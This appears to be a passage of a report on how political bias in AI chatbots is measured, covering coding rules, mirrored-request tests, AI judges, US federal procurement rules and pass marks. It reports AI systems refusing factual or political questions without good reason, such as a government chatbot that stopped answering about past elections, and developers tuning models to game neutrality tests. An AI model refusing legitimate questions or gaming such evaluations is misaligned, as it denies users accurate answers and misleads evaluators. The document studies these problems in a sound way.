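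The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* also reports that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty. The invented assistant's answer would count as "both", and so would an answer with five arguments for abolition and one for retention. The coding rule detects a missing side but doesn't measure how well the answer presents the sides it includes.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong, describes a replication with two of the models. The *Post*'s instructions had also asked for 9th-grade language and told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The replication removed the instructions in stages, then dropped questions built around a fringe position, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

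| Conditions | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning |
|---|---|---|
| As the *Post* reported | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Replication without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Replication without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

With the *Post*'s own instructions, the replication gave figures close to the published ones, so the reporter's coding seems sound. The instructions were a bigger problem, because few users ask for 30 words on gun control. But a tight limit doesn't force a model to take one side, since Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words 93% of the time. The limit helps explain why the *Post*'s figures were so high, but not why the models differed so much under it.

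The objection to the fringe questions is stronger. One asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so that answer is poor evidence of a left-wing slant. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for conquest, and under the *Post*'s rule this made it count as more balanced. The percentages suggest that the replication collected five answers to each of 30 questions and dropped 11 of the questions. If so, GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning side in about 65% of its answers to the dropped questions and 16% of its answers to the rest.

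However, the replication still found evidence of slant in GPT-5.5's answers. AI judges scored the answers to the remaining questions again, this time for any preference between the sides. They found at least some preference for the left in 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's, so many answers that gave both sides evidently still favoured one.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

A more detailed rule can cover faults other than a missing side. For its October 2025 test, OpenAI looked through its models' answers and defined five kinds of bias. The examples here apply them to the death penalty:

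| Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|
| Dismissing the user's view | Putting the user's phrase "justice for victims" in scare quotes |
| Escalating the user's view | Replying to an angry abolitionist that executions are barbaric |
| Stating a political opinion as its own | "I think the death penalty should end" |
| Uneven coverage | Giving only the case for abolition when the user asked for no particular side |
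| Refusing without a valid reason | Declining to discuss executions at all |

An AI judge, GPT-5 in its "thinking" mode, followed written instructions for each kind of bias and then gave the answer an overall score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. OpenAI also wrote a reference answer to each question to check the judge. The highest scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. The then-new GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, uneven coverage or escalation.

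Separate scores for the five faults help developers, because scare quotes and refusals need different fixes. The overall score is harder to interpret. Even OpenAI's reference answers did not score zero, so readers need their average score as a baseline to judge whether 0.1 is good. The score also doesn't show the direction of a slant, so a model that inflames liberals and one that inflames conservatives could both get 0.1. OpenAI partly made up for this by comparing results on questions with different slants.

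Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) object in *NewsBench* that deriving the criteria from the models' own answers is circular. The criteria would omit any fault that was rare in those answers or that OpenAI's staff didn't notice. The test also left out web search, so it can't detect slant that comes from the pages an assistant finds.

### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 mirrored pairs on 150 topics. The tasks include writing persuasive essays, stories and jokes, evaluating evidence, and giving an opinion. A pair on the death penalty might ask for one essay in favor of abolishing it and another in favor of keeping it.

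Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three points. The first was even-handedness, meaning whether both answers were equally helpful, with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score badly if one essay had three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points. The other two points were whether each answer acknowledged the opposing view and whether the tested model had refused.

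The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as about equal. These models are more than a year old, and the test conditions weren't identical. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's hidden instructions, which told them to behave even-handedly, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without any. Anthropic says that such instructions can appreciably change the results, so the setup may explain part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5, although Gemini scored highest without them.

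Opus acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet in 35%, a figure that Anthropic corrected from 28% eleven days after publication. A higher rate isn't obviously better, since someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want a paragraph for the other side. A difference in rates between the two political sides matters more, but the overall rate doesn't show it. If an assistant added caveats to 62% of conservative essays and 30% of liberal ones, the average would be 46%, the same as if it had added them to 46% of each.

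An overall refusal rate can also hide a difference between the two sides. Opus refused 5% of requests, which could mean 5% from each side or 10% from one side and none from the other. Testers should publish both figures separately for each side.

### Slant and inconsistency

Suppose an auditor sends an assistant 50 mirrored pairs of requests and judges that it treated both requests alike in 44 of them, a score of 88%. Whether the assistant is slanted depends on which side it favored in the other six.

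| Assistant | Treated alike | Left-leaning request got the better answer | Right-leaning request got the better answer | Score | Net slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 44 | 6 | 0 | 88% | 12 points left |
| B | 44 | 3 | 3 | 88% | 0 |
| C | 47 | 3 | 0 | 94% | 6 points left |

The net slant is the difference between the two columns of uneven pairs, divided by 50. Assistants A and B have the same even-handedness score, but A consistently does better work for the left, while B favours neither side consistently. Assistant C has the highest score, but its three uneven pairs all favour the left, so it looks more slanted than B.

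With so few uneven pairs, chance alone could make them all favour one side. If each pair were equally likely to favour either side, six would all favour the same one about 3% of the time, and three would do so 25% of the time. The evidence against A is therefore fairly good, and the evidence against C is weak. The 88% is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 94%.

B's even split could also come from real slants that cancel out. B might do better work for the left on the death penalty and for the right on taxes, just as newspapers' endorsements leaned in opposite directions on gay rights and the minimum wage. To find out, the auditor can rerun the six pairs several times. A slant on one issue will recur, while random differences will disappear or favor the other side.

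Anthropic's post gives the even-handedness scores but not how many of the uneven pairs favoured each side. GPT-5's score of 89% means that roughly 150 of its pairs were uneven, and Opus's 95% means that roughly 70 were. If GPT-5's uneven pairs were divided equally between the two sides and Opus's all favoured one side, Opus would have the larger slant.

### Sorting the request before judging the answer

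Whether a one-sided answer is a fault depends on the request. A user who asks for an essay against the death penalty should get one, while a user who asks whether to abolish it should get both sides. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, built this distinction into its NewsBench test. It developed the test from interviews with senior journalists, policy experts, intelligence professionals and government leaders, who settled on a flowchart that sorts each request by type and then applies the standards for that type.

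| Type of request | Example on the death penalty | Neutral behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Has a court ever exonerated someone on death row? | State the fact |
| Directed | Write a speech for retaining the death penalty | Do the task faithfully |
| Loaded | Why do liberals care more about murderers than victims? | Correct the premise without overcorrecting |
| Normative | Should the country abolish the death penalty? | Balance the positions |
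| Open-ended | Tell me about the death penalty | Avoid one-sided framing |

(The types and the general principles come from Wilde and colleagues, but the examples and the matching of some principles to types are illustrations.)

The flowchart ends in a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality". If the answer fails, a second flowchart classifies it as leaning left, leaning right or having no clear lean. The classification depends partly on which loaded premises the answer accepted and whether it demanded more proof from one side.

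The experts who applied the rules to about 160 test answers agreed well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.72 on neutrality and 0.65 on the direction of the lean. An AI judge then reproduced the neutrality verdicts with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge applies a label wrongly or misses cases that deserve it.

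In May 2026 Wilde and colleagues put 3,135 prompts to each of four models, with web search available:

| Model | Neutral answers | Direction of failures with a clear lean | Answers with no false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each right | 75.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each right | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each right | 91.1% |
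| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each left | 57.1% |

Gemini and Claude have almost the same share of neutral answers, but Claude's failures are more lopsided. If all the failures had a clear lean, the net slant would be about 11 points left for Gemini, 15 left for Claude, 22 left for GPT-5.5 and 18 right for Grok. The true figures are probably smaller, because the ratios exclude failures without a clear lean. Wilde and colleagues did not say how many of these there were.

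Grok 4.3 leaned right in NewsBench but slightly left in the *Post*'s test. The lean in the *Post*'s test came from a difference of two answers, which could easily be chance. NewsBench also includes loaded and adversarial requests, which may bring out different behaviour.

Adding requirements makes every assistant look worse. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's finding that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This figure is not a measure of political bias, because failing on any one of the three was enough for an answer to be counted. An assistant that passed each of three unrelated tests 80% of the time would still fail at least one in 49% of its answers.

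Forum AI uses the flowchart to settle a question that the *Post* and Anthropic left to the coder, but it keeps the full version secret. Outsiders can read the general principles but can't apply the procedure themselves, which removes much of the value of an operational definition. Forum AI also withholds its test questions so that developers can't train on them, a reason for secrecy that is stronger for the questions than for the rules.

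### How far to trust an AI judge

An AI judge can score thousands of answers overnight, and a developer can rerun it on every new version of a model. Human graders are slower and less consistent. In Anthropic's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time.

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong, though. If two judges each call 90% of pairs even-handed at random, they will agree on 82% of them, so 92% agreement is only a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Two judges can also share a blind spot. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) warn in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* that two models may both call an answer balanced when an expert would not.

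Judges can also read the same instructions differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* examines why GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as failures because that answer hadn't done what the user asked. Claude's reading fits the purpose of the test better, since a developer could otherwise pass by writing an essay for one side and politely avoiding the other side's request.

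In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall criticises OpenAI and Anthropic for using their own models to judge bias. A model may not detect a slant that it shares, and the public has little reason to trust a company that evaluates its own models. He also reports that AI ratings of political bias often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

Anthropic's judge placed Gemini and Grok above both Claude models, which is some evidence against simple favouritism. Anthropic also published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test with another judge. The choice of criteria is harder to check. Anthropic trained Claude to be even-handed and then measured even-handedness, which gave its models an advantage. An independent judge applying the same criteria would not remove that advantage.

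The difference from public opinion is less clearly a fault. Readers in the PARETO study thought one-sided answers that favored their own position were slightly fairer than balanced ones, so a judge that matched them exactly would repeat that mistake. But if a judge finds no slant where both Democrats and Republicans see one, the auditor should assume the judge missed something until a close reading shows otherwise.

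Hall and Jillian Fisher, who led the paper on approximating neutrality, both co-wrote NewsBench, which uses experts as the standard. Forum AI has an interest too, because arguments for independent evaluation also support its work. Its judges still run on the companies' models, with Claude Opus 4.6 used to classify whether an answer is neutral and GPT-5.4 to classify which way it leans. Goldfarb and colleagues report that judges adjusted to match experts did much better than unadjusted ones, but the controlled comparison covered source quality, not neutrality.

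Even a good judge's mistakes can distort a score. Averaged over neutral and non-neutral answers, the NewsBench judge gave the experts' verdict 85% of the time. Suppose it gets 15% of each kind wrong. A perfectly neutral assistant would then score only 85%. An assistant with a true share p of neutral answers would score

0.85p + 0.15(1 − p)

Solving for p raises Gemini's 83.0% to about 97% and GPT-5.5's 74.8% to about 85%, so the gap grows from 8 points to 12. The correction is rough because it relies on about 160 test answers. It also assumes the judge makes the same mistakes with every model, which may be wrong when a Claude model judges Claude.

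Auditors can test a judge for slant before using it. They take balanced answers and have a person remove one argument from the left's case in half of them and one from the right's case in the other half. A fair judge should detect both kinds of cut equally often. If it detects 80% of the cuts to the left's case but only 60% of the cuts to the right's, it will understate any assistant's leftward slant. People should also check a random sample of the real verdicts, and the auditor should report their disagreements with the judge separately for each political direction.

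### When mirrored requests deserve different answers

Two requests can mirror each other in wording and still differ in how well the evidence supports them. Suppose an auditor asks an assistant what research shows that executions cost less than life imprisonment, and then what research shows that they cost more. American studies generally support the second claim, so an accurate assistant would say in its first answer that most of the evidence contradicts the claim, and list several studies in its second.

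Under Anthropic's rule, a judge looks for similar strength of evidence and could mark this pair as uneven. The assistant could then raise its score only by inventing support for the weaker claim or leaving out support for the stronger one, and either would create false balance. This problem could arise in practice because Anthropic's tasks include requests such as "what research backs up" a position.

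The same difficulty affects the *Post*'s test. The LessWrong post argues that ample evidence shows tariffs do harm, and that most Republicans used to cite it, so an answer that criticises tariffs isn't necessarily left-wing. The Decoder objects more broadly that some right-leaning positions on the tested topics conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. The objection works for narrow factual claims, but it can also excuse one-sided answers to questions of value. Evidence that tariffs raise prices doesn't settle whether a country should accept higher prices to protect an industry, so a fair answer still has to include the argument for doing so.

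Auditors should therefore sort the pairs into requests for advocacy and questions about evidence before they run the test. For persuasive essays, speeches and jokes, the assistant should put equal effort into both requests, because the user has asked for advocacy. An essay for the side with weaker evidence may have to rely more on moral arguments, but it can be just as well written. For questions about evidence, the assistant should apply the same standard of proof to both sides, even if this leads to different conclusions. A fact-checker can list the main findings for each request in advance, and the judge can score each answer by how many it reports accurately.

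A reader commenting on the LessWrong post suggested testing whether a model follows evidence and logic equally far for both sides. Auditors could do this by controlling the evidence, as Hassell and his co-authors controlled the pitches. The auditors would write a summary of an invented study of executions and murder rates, then a second version with only the result reversed, and ask the assistant in separate conversations how convincing each study is. Because the sample, method and effect size are the same, the assistant should find the same weaknesses in both. It might reasonably be more sceptical of a result that contradicts earlier research, but the earlier research on deterrence is inconclusive. If the assistant calls the sample too small only when the study finds that executions deter murder, it is holding one side to a higher standard.

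## Comparing the measures, setting a pass mark and reporting the result

An auditor who counts links and one who surveys readers can reach opposite conclusions about the same company's AI, so anyone setting a pass mark has to choose a measure first. The US government wants to buy only neutral models, but it hasn't named a measure of neutrality.

### Gemini and Grok under different measures

Researchers have tested Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok with most of the methods described so far. The table lists the results roughly from the oldest models to the newest. It includes the *Washington Post*'s test from *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026).

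| Test | Models | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's combined index | Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Grok Beta | The two most slanted of 20 models | Second least slanted |
| Yang's count of news links | Google's search models, spring 2025 | Largest left-leaning share of three providers | Not tested |
| Readers' ratings in *AI's Political Architecture* | Late summer 2025 | Neutral | Most left-slanted |
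| Approval in Stray and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 | Liberals approved more | Almost equal approval |
| *Washington Post* coding | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 | Both sides in over 90% of answers | Slightly more left-only than right-only answers |
| NewsBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 | Most neutral of four, with failures mostly to the left | Least neutral of four, with failures mostly to the right |

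Part of the explanation is that the models changed. Google replaced Gemini 1.5 long before the *Post* ran its test, and may have made later versions more balanced. xAI has changed Grok abruptly. *AI's Political Architecture* mentions hasty changes in 2025 that led Grok to call itself "MechaHitler".

But new versions can't explain all the differences. Yang's data come from March to May 2025. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall published their first ratings that May, and readers already saw almost no slant in Gemini. Google's models therefore had the most left-leaning links and some of the least slanted answers in the same spring. The *Post* and NewsBench also got different results for the same version of Grok, 4.3.

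The questions also differed. Most of the people in Yang's data asked about subjects such as technology and sport, while Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked about contested policies. According to Schaul, the *Post* modelled its test on their research and used political questions from it. The two tests gave consistent results for Gemini, even though they used different versions of it and one relied on a reporter's coding while the other surveyed the public. This could mean that Gemini is balanced in general, or that it handles those particular questions well.

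Finally, the tests measure different things, so they can give different results for the same answer and all be correct. An answer on the death penalty can link only to left-leaning newspapers, give both sides equal space and still please liberals more than conservatives. It would score as slanted to the left on Yang's method, balanced on the *Post*'s and liberal-leaning on the approval test.

To find out why two results differ, auditors should change one thing at a time. They can score the same answers with both measures, ask the same version new questions, or ask a new version the same questions. Once a company withdraws a model, auditors can no longer question it, so they need to keep every answer they collect.

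### Why an average of several measures can mislead

Rozado tried to settle such disagreements by combining four measures. He compared each model's phrases with those of each party in Congress. He used GPT-4o-mini to classify the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning, and to rate how positively the models wrote about public figures on each side. Finally, he gave every model three political quizzes, ten times each.

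The four results are in different units, so he converted each one to a z-score, which states how far a model is from the average of the models tested:

z = (x − m) / s

Here x is the model's result on one measure, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all the models' results. He then averaged each model's four z-scores with equal weight.

Suppose an auditor does this for three assistants, measuring both the slant readers perceive and the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning links. A negative number means a left slant on both measures.

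| Assistant | Perceived slant | z | Gap in links | z | Average z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.02 | 1.22 | −20 points | −1.22 | 0 |
| B | −0.10 | 0 | −19 points | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.18 | −1.22 | −18 points | 1.22 | 0 |

The three assistants tie with an average of zero, although readers see nine times as much slant in C as in A. Their gaps in links differ by only two points, but standardising gives that small difference the same weight as the large one in readers' ratings. An average of zero means only that an assistant is typical of this group, but it makes all three look neutral even though they lean left on both measures.

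Another problem with Rozado's index is that GPT-4o-mini supplied two of the four measures, so any slant in that model affected half of the index. Four of the five models he ranked as least biased were also small, with two to seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). The base models scored as even less biased, which Rozado suggests may be because their incoherent writing blurs any slant. The same may be true of the small conversational models, in which case the index partly rewards poor writing.

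He acknowledges that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking. Adding Yang's count of links or a survey of readers could have moved Gemini's position in either direction.

Averaging several measures makes sense when they are imperfect estimates of the same thing, such as the verdicts of three AI judges that apply the same rule. When the measures capture different things, auditors should publish each result separately, because readers' priorities differ. A newspaper editor choosing an AI research assistant may care most about links, while a school may care most about whether both sides' arguments appear.

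### Checking that a measure works

Auditors can test a measure before relying on it, for example by checking whether it agrees with another method. Rozado's phrase scores passed this check for news outlets, but they may work less well for assistants. Outlets range from Breitbart to Daily Kos, while most assistants are probably much closer together, and the same amount of error obscures small differences more than large ones.

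A measure that ranks news outlets well could rank assistants badly if the assistants' true slants vary less. For example, if the measure's errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the true slants of news outlets have a standard deviation of 2, the scores will correlate with the true slants at 0.89. If the true slants of assistants have a standard deviation of 0.5, with the same errors, the correlation falls to 0.45.

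Agreement between two measures is also weak evidence when both rely on the same people. Stray and colleagues found that readers' ratings of approval, fairness and bias correlated strongly, as ratings of news articles did in earlier studies. But each reader gave all the ratings in one sitting, so someone who disliked an answer could easily have rated it worse on all three.

Another check is to measure something with a known slant. All four of Rozado's methods placed LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT on the intended sides, although the phrase count only barely did so for RightwingGPT. In the PARETO study, the conservative side's approval was 0.26 higher than the liberal side's for one-sided conservative answers and 0.28 lower for one-sided liberal answers. These gaps are almost equal and opposite, which suggests that the measure itself has little slant.

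These are easy tests, because nearly any measure should detect an answer that argues for only one side. A harder test would start with a death penalty answer that gives three good arguments for each side, then remove the arguments for retention one at a time. The score should move left at each step. If it moves only when the last argument is removed, the measure can detect that a side is missing but not that it has fewer arguments.

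Auditors should also check that the result holds when the questions are reworded. They can write two sets of questions with the same meaning, score the assistant on each, and test whether the scores differ by more than chance would produce. In the LessWrong replication of the *Post*'s test, removing instructions about matters such as reading level nearly halved GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers, which suggests that the original result reflected the prompt as much as the model.

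The new wording must keep both the meaning and the political charge of the original, because models may answer angry questions less well.

A measure can pass all these checks and still have its neutral point in the wrong place, so whoever sets a pass mark has to justify that point separately.

### What the US government asks of vendors

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), signed on 23 July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "unbiased AI principles". "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

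The order also forbids developers to "intentionally encode" partisan judgments in a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The measures in the table can find that a model leans left, but not whether its developer intended that or it came from the training text. A vendor can also meet the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as test results or the model's hidden instructions.

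In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). This guidance gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. It repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It expires after two years unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

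Under the guidance, agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources that help people use the product
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

The summary often includes test scores, but the guidance doesn't require any of them to cover politics. So an agency can buy a model without seeing a test of political bias.

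Agencies may ask vendors for more evidence, particularly for models that the public will use. This can include the hidden instructions, details of training and content filters, any changes made to comply with foreign regulations, and the results and methods of the vendor's own bias tests. The guidance mentions "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example, which would cover the mirrored requests that Anthropic uses. It doesn't require that method or any other, and it sets no reference point or pass mark.

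This lets the vendor choose the measure. Given the results in the table, Google could submit readers' ratings of Gemini and leave out the links. In Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the government, then had to write the principles into a contract clause. Its June 2026 draft required models to be "developed and monitored" in line with them, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the principles were among the points of dispute when companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia commented on the draft.

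The final version mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The clause keeps most of the truth-seeking principle but little of the neutrality principle, although the executive order still requires agencies to follow both.

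The government keeps the right to run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. Contractors must report within seven days any material change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. Without a named measure of bias, a contractor can't be sure which changes it has to report. For example, an update could make a model's answers seem more balanced to readers but also make the model link to more left-leaning sources.

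The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's usual purchasing rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue of contracts in November and start formal rulemaking later.

### The government's case and the free-speech objection

The government argues that it is acting as a customer. The order says the federal government "should be hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market, but has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Its example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. An agency that wants pictures for a history exhibition has good reason to reject that product.

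Critics worry that the government could use its purchases to influence what companies' models say to everyone. Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* asks what a ban on ideological dogmas means in practice. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, supports testing models for bias. But in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) she objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", because officials could label content they dislike as ideological and refuse to work with the company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says the final clause still leaves some room for such pressure, though less than the earlier drafts did.

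American law gives the government wide freedom to choose what it buys, but less freedom to use its money to control speech elsewhere. In 2013, the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not require organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution in return for funds to fight AIDS. Whether the AI rules raise a similar problem depends partly on how vendors can meet them. Giving the government's copy separate instructions need not affect the public's version, but retraining the model that everyone uses would change the public's version too.

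Trump's remarks make the narrow defence harder to accept. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that at the signing he encouraged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology. The order also singles out ideas from one side of politics. It counts incorporating concepts such as "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" as DEI, so an official could object to a balanced answer on affirmative action because it explains what supporters believe.

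A named measure would limit this discretion. If GSA published its definition, its reference point and how much slant it would tolerate, a vendor could show that it had met them, and a court could check whether officials had applied them equally to both sides. But the government would then be writing an official definition of political neutrality, which has its own dangers. Requiring vendors to publish a full account of their tests, without prescribing the result, seems safer. It is also close to the order's instruction to "avoid over-prescription".

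The two principles can also conflict. The US government launched its own chatbot on America.gov on 29 September 2026. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted the president's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering some political questions, including ones about past elections. Refusing to answer avoids a partisan dispute, but the principle of truth-seeking requires the chatbot to answer a factual question about who won.

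### Setting a pass mark

No assistant will score exactly zero, and the centre of any scale is uncertain, so a pass mark should be a range. Suppose slant is scored from −3 to +3 and an auditor allows scores between −0.25 and +0.25. An assistant passes if the whole 95% interval around its score lies within that range.

With the 150-topic plan described earlier, the standard error was 0.07. An assistant that scores −0.10 has an interval from −0.24 to +0.04, so it passes. With the 30-topic plan, the standard error was 0.15, and the same score has an interval from −0.39 to +0.19. That result is inconclusive, so the auditor needs to test more topics.

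If the test instead passed any assistant whose score isn't significantly different from zero, a company could improve its chances of passing by asking fewer questions. An assistant that scores −0.25 on 30 topics has an interval from −0.54 to +0.04, which includes zero, so it would pass. With the same score on 150 topics, the interval would be −0.39 to −0.11, and it would fail.

The width of the range should be based on evidence about what models can achieve and what people notice. In the PARETO study, GPT's balanced answers had an average gap of 0.01 between the two sides' approval, so a limit of 0.05 looks achievable. Of the five models, only Grok would have met this limit with its default answers. But both sides approved of Claude's answers more than Grok's, so the pass mark also needs a minimum level of approval.

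Grok also leaned in opposite directions on different issues, which offset each other in its average. A limit for each topic would catch this, but it has to be looser than the limit on the average because results for single topics are less certain.

Suppose the limit is a gap of 0.10 on each of 20 topics, and the standard error for one topic is 0.04. A perfectly balanced assistant would exceed the limit on any given topic about 1.2% of the time, and on at least one of the 20 about 22% of the time. The auditor can retest each failed topic with new readers and fail the assistant only if the same topic exceeds the limit again. This reduces the chance of wrongly failing a balanced assistant to about 0.3%. A topic with a true gap of 0.15 would still fail both times in about 80% of audits.

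Accuracy needs its own pass mark, and a good score for balance must not make up for failing it. Otherwise a developer could offset an assistant's false claims about executions by dividing them equally between the two sides.

### What happens when developers train to the test

Once a score affects sales, developers will train their models to improve it. Stray and colleagues write that AI companies have already responded to the executive order by tuning their models against various neutrality tests. This can be useful, because a model that learns to give both sides' best arguments to pass a test has become more balanced. It is a problem if developers can raise the score more easily without making the model more balanced, for example by training it to cite one think tank from each side or add words such as "complex" to a one-sided answer.

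Auditors can detect this by keeping some of the questions secret. Suppose readers saw a slant of 0.17 in an old model on both the published and the secret questions. After training, the slant is 0.03 on the published questions and 0.12 on the secret ones. It fell by 0.14 on the published questions but only 0.05 on the secret ones, so about a third of the improvement carried over to questions the developer hadn't seen.

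Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help if the scoring rule is flawed, because a model that has learned to sound cautious will do so on any question. Auditors therefore need a second measure that works differently. If readers' ratings improve after training but a checklist shows that the same arguments are still missing, the model has probably only learned to change its tone.

The rules should stay public even when the questions are secret. A developer who knows that the test rewards equal treatment of both sides can work towards that honestly, but one who has to guess what officials mean by "ideological content" will probably make its assistant avoid politics altogether. Auditors can replace the secret questions every year and publish the old ones so outsiders can check whether they were fair.

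Government pressure could also make the training one-sided. If a vendor fears losing contracts only over left-leaning answers, it has a reason to remove those and leave the right-leaning ones alone. A passing range with limits on both sides would also penalise the model if it moved too far right.

### What to report

Readers need nine pieces of information to judge a claim that an assistant is neutral. The right-hand column shows how an auditor might fill them in for the invented assistant.

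| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Definition | People on opposing sides of an issue approve of the answers equally and as much as possible |
| Reference point | Equal approval from US adults who support and oppose each policy, November 2026 |
| Prompts | 150 policy topics drawn at random from party platforms, three wordings each, with 30 topics kept secret |
| Product version and date | The public app with search on and memory off, the exact model name, 2–13 November 2026 |
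| Raters | 9,000 adults from an online panel, equally divided on each issue, who didn't know the product's name |
| Uncertainty | Liberals' approval was higher by 0.03, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.05, calculated by resampling topics |
| Results by topic | The gap exceeded 0.10 twice on the death penalty (towards opponents) and on tariffs (towards supporters) |
| Refusals | 2% of requests favouring the left and 6% of those favouring the right |
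| Factual accuracy | Fact-checkers found at least one false claim in 8% of answers, with errors listed by the side they helped |

These results would meet a limit of 0.05 on the average but fail a limit of 0.10 per topic. The assistant also refuses requests from the right three times as often as those from the left, which the approval scores alone would not show.

A report should give factual accuracy alongside the slant score because the two can rank assistants differently. In NewsBench, GPT-5.5 gave the most answers without a false claim but ranked third of four for neutrality. A buyer who saw only one of those results might choose a different product than a buyer who saw both.

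The auditor should also list every measure it tried. Otherwise a company can run several tests and publish only the most flattering result. *AI's Political Architecture* proposes that outside organisations verify what companies say about their models, while leaving the companies free to resolve disputed questions in different ways. Those organisations would need the models' saved answers as well as the scores, so that they could apply a different measure or reference point to the same text.
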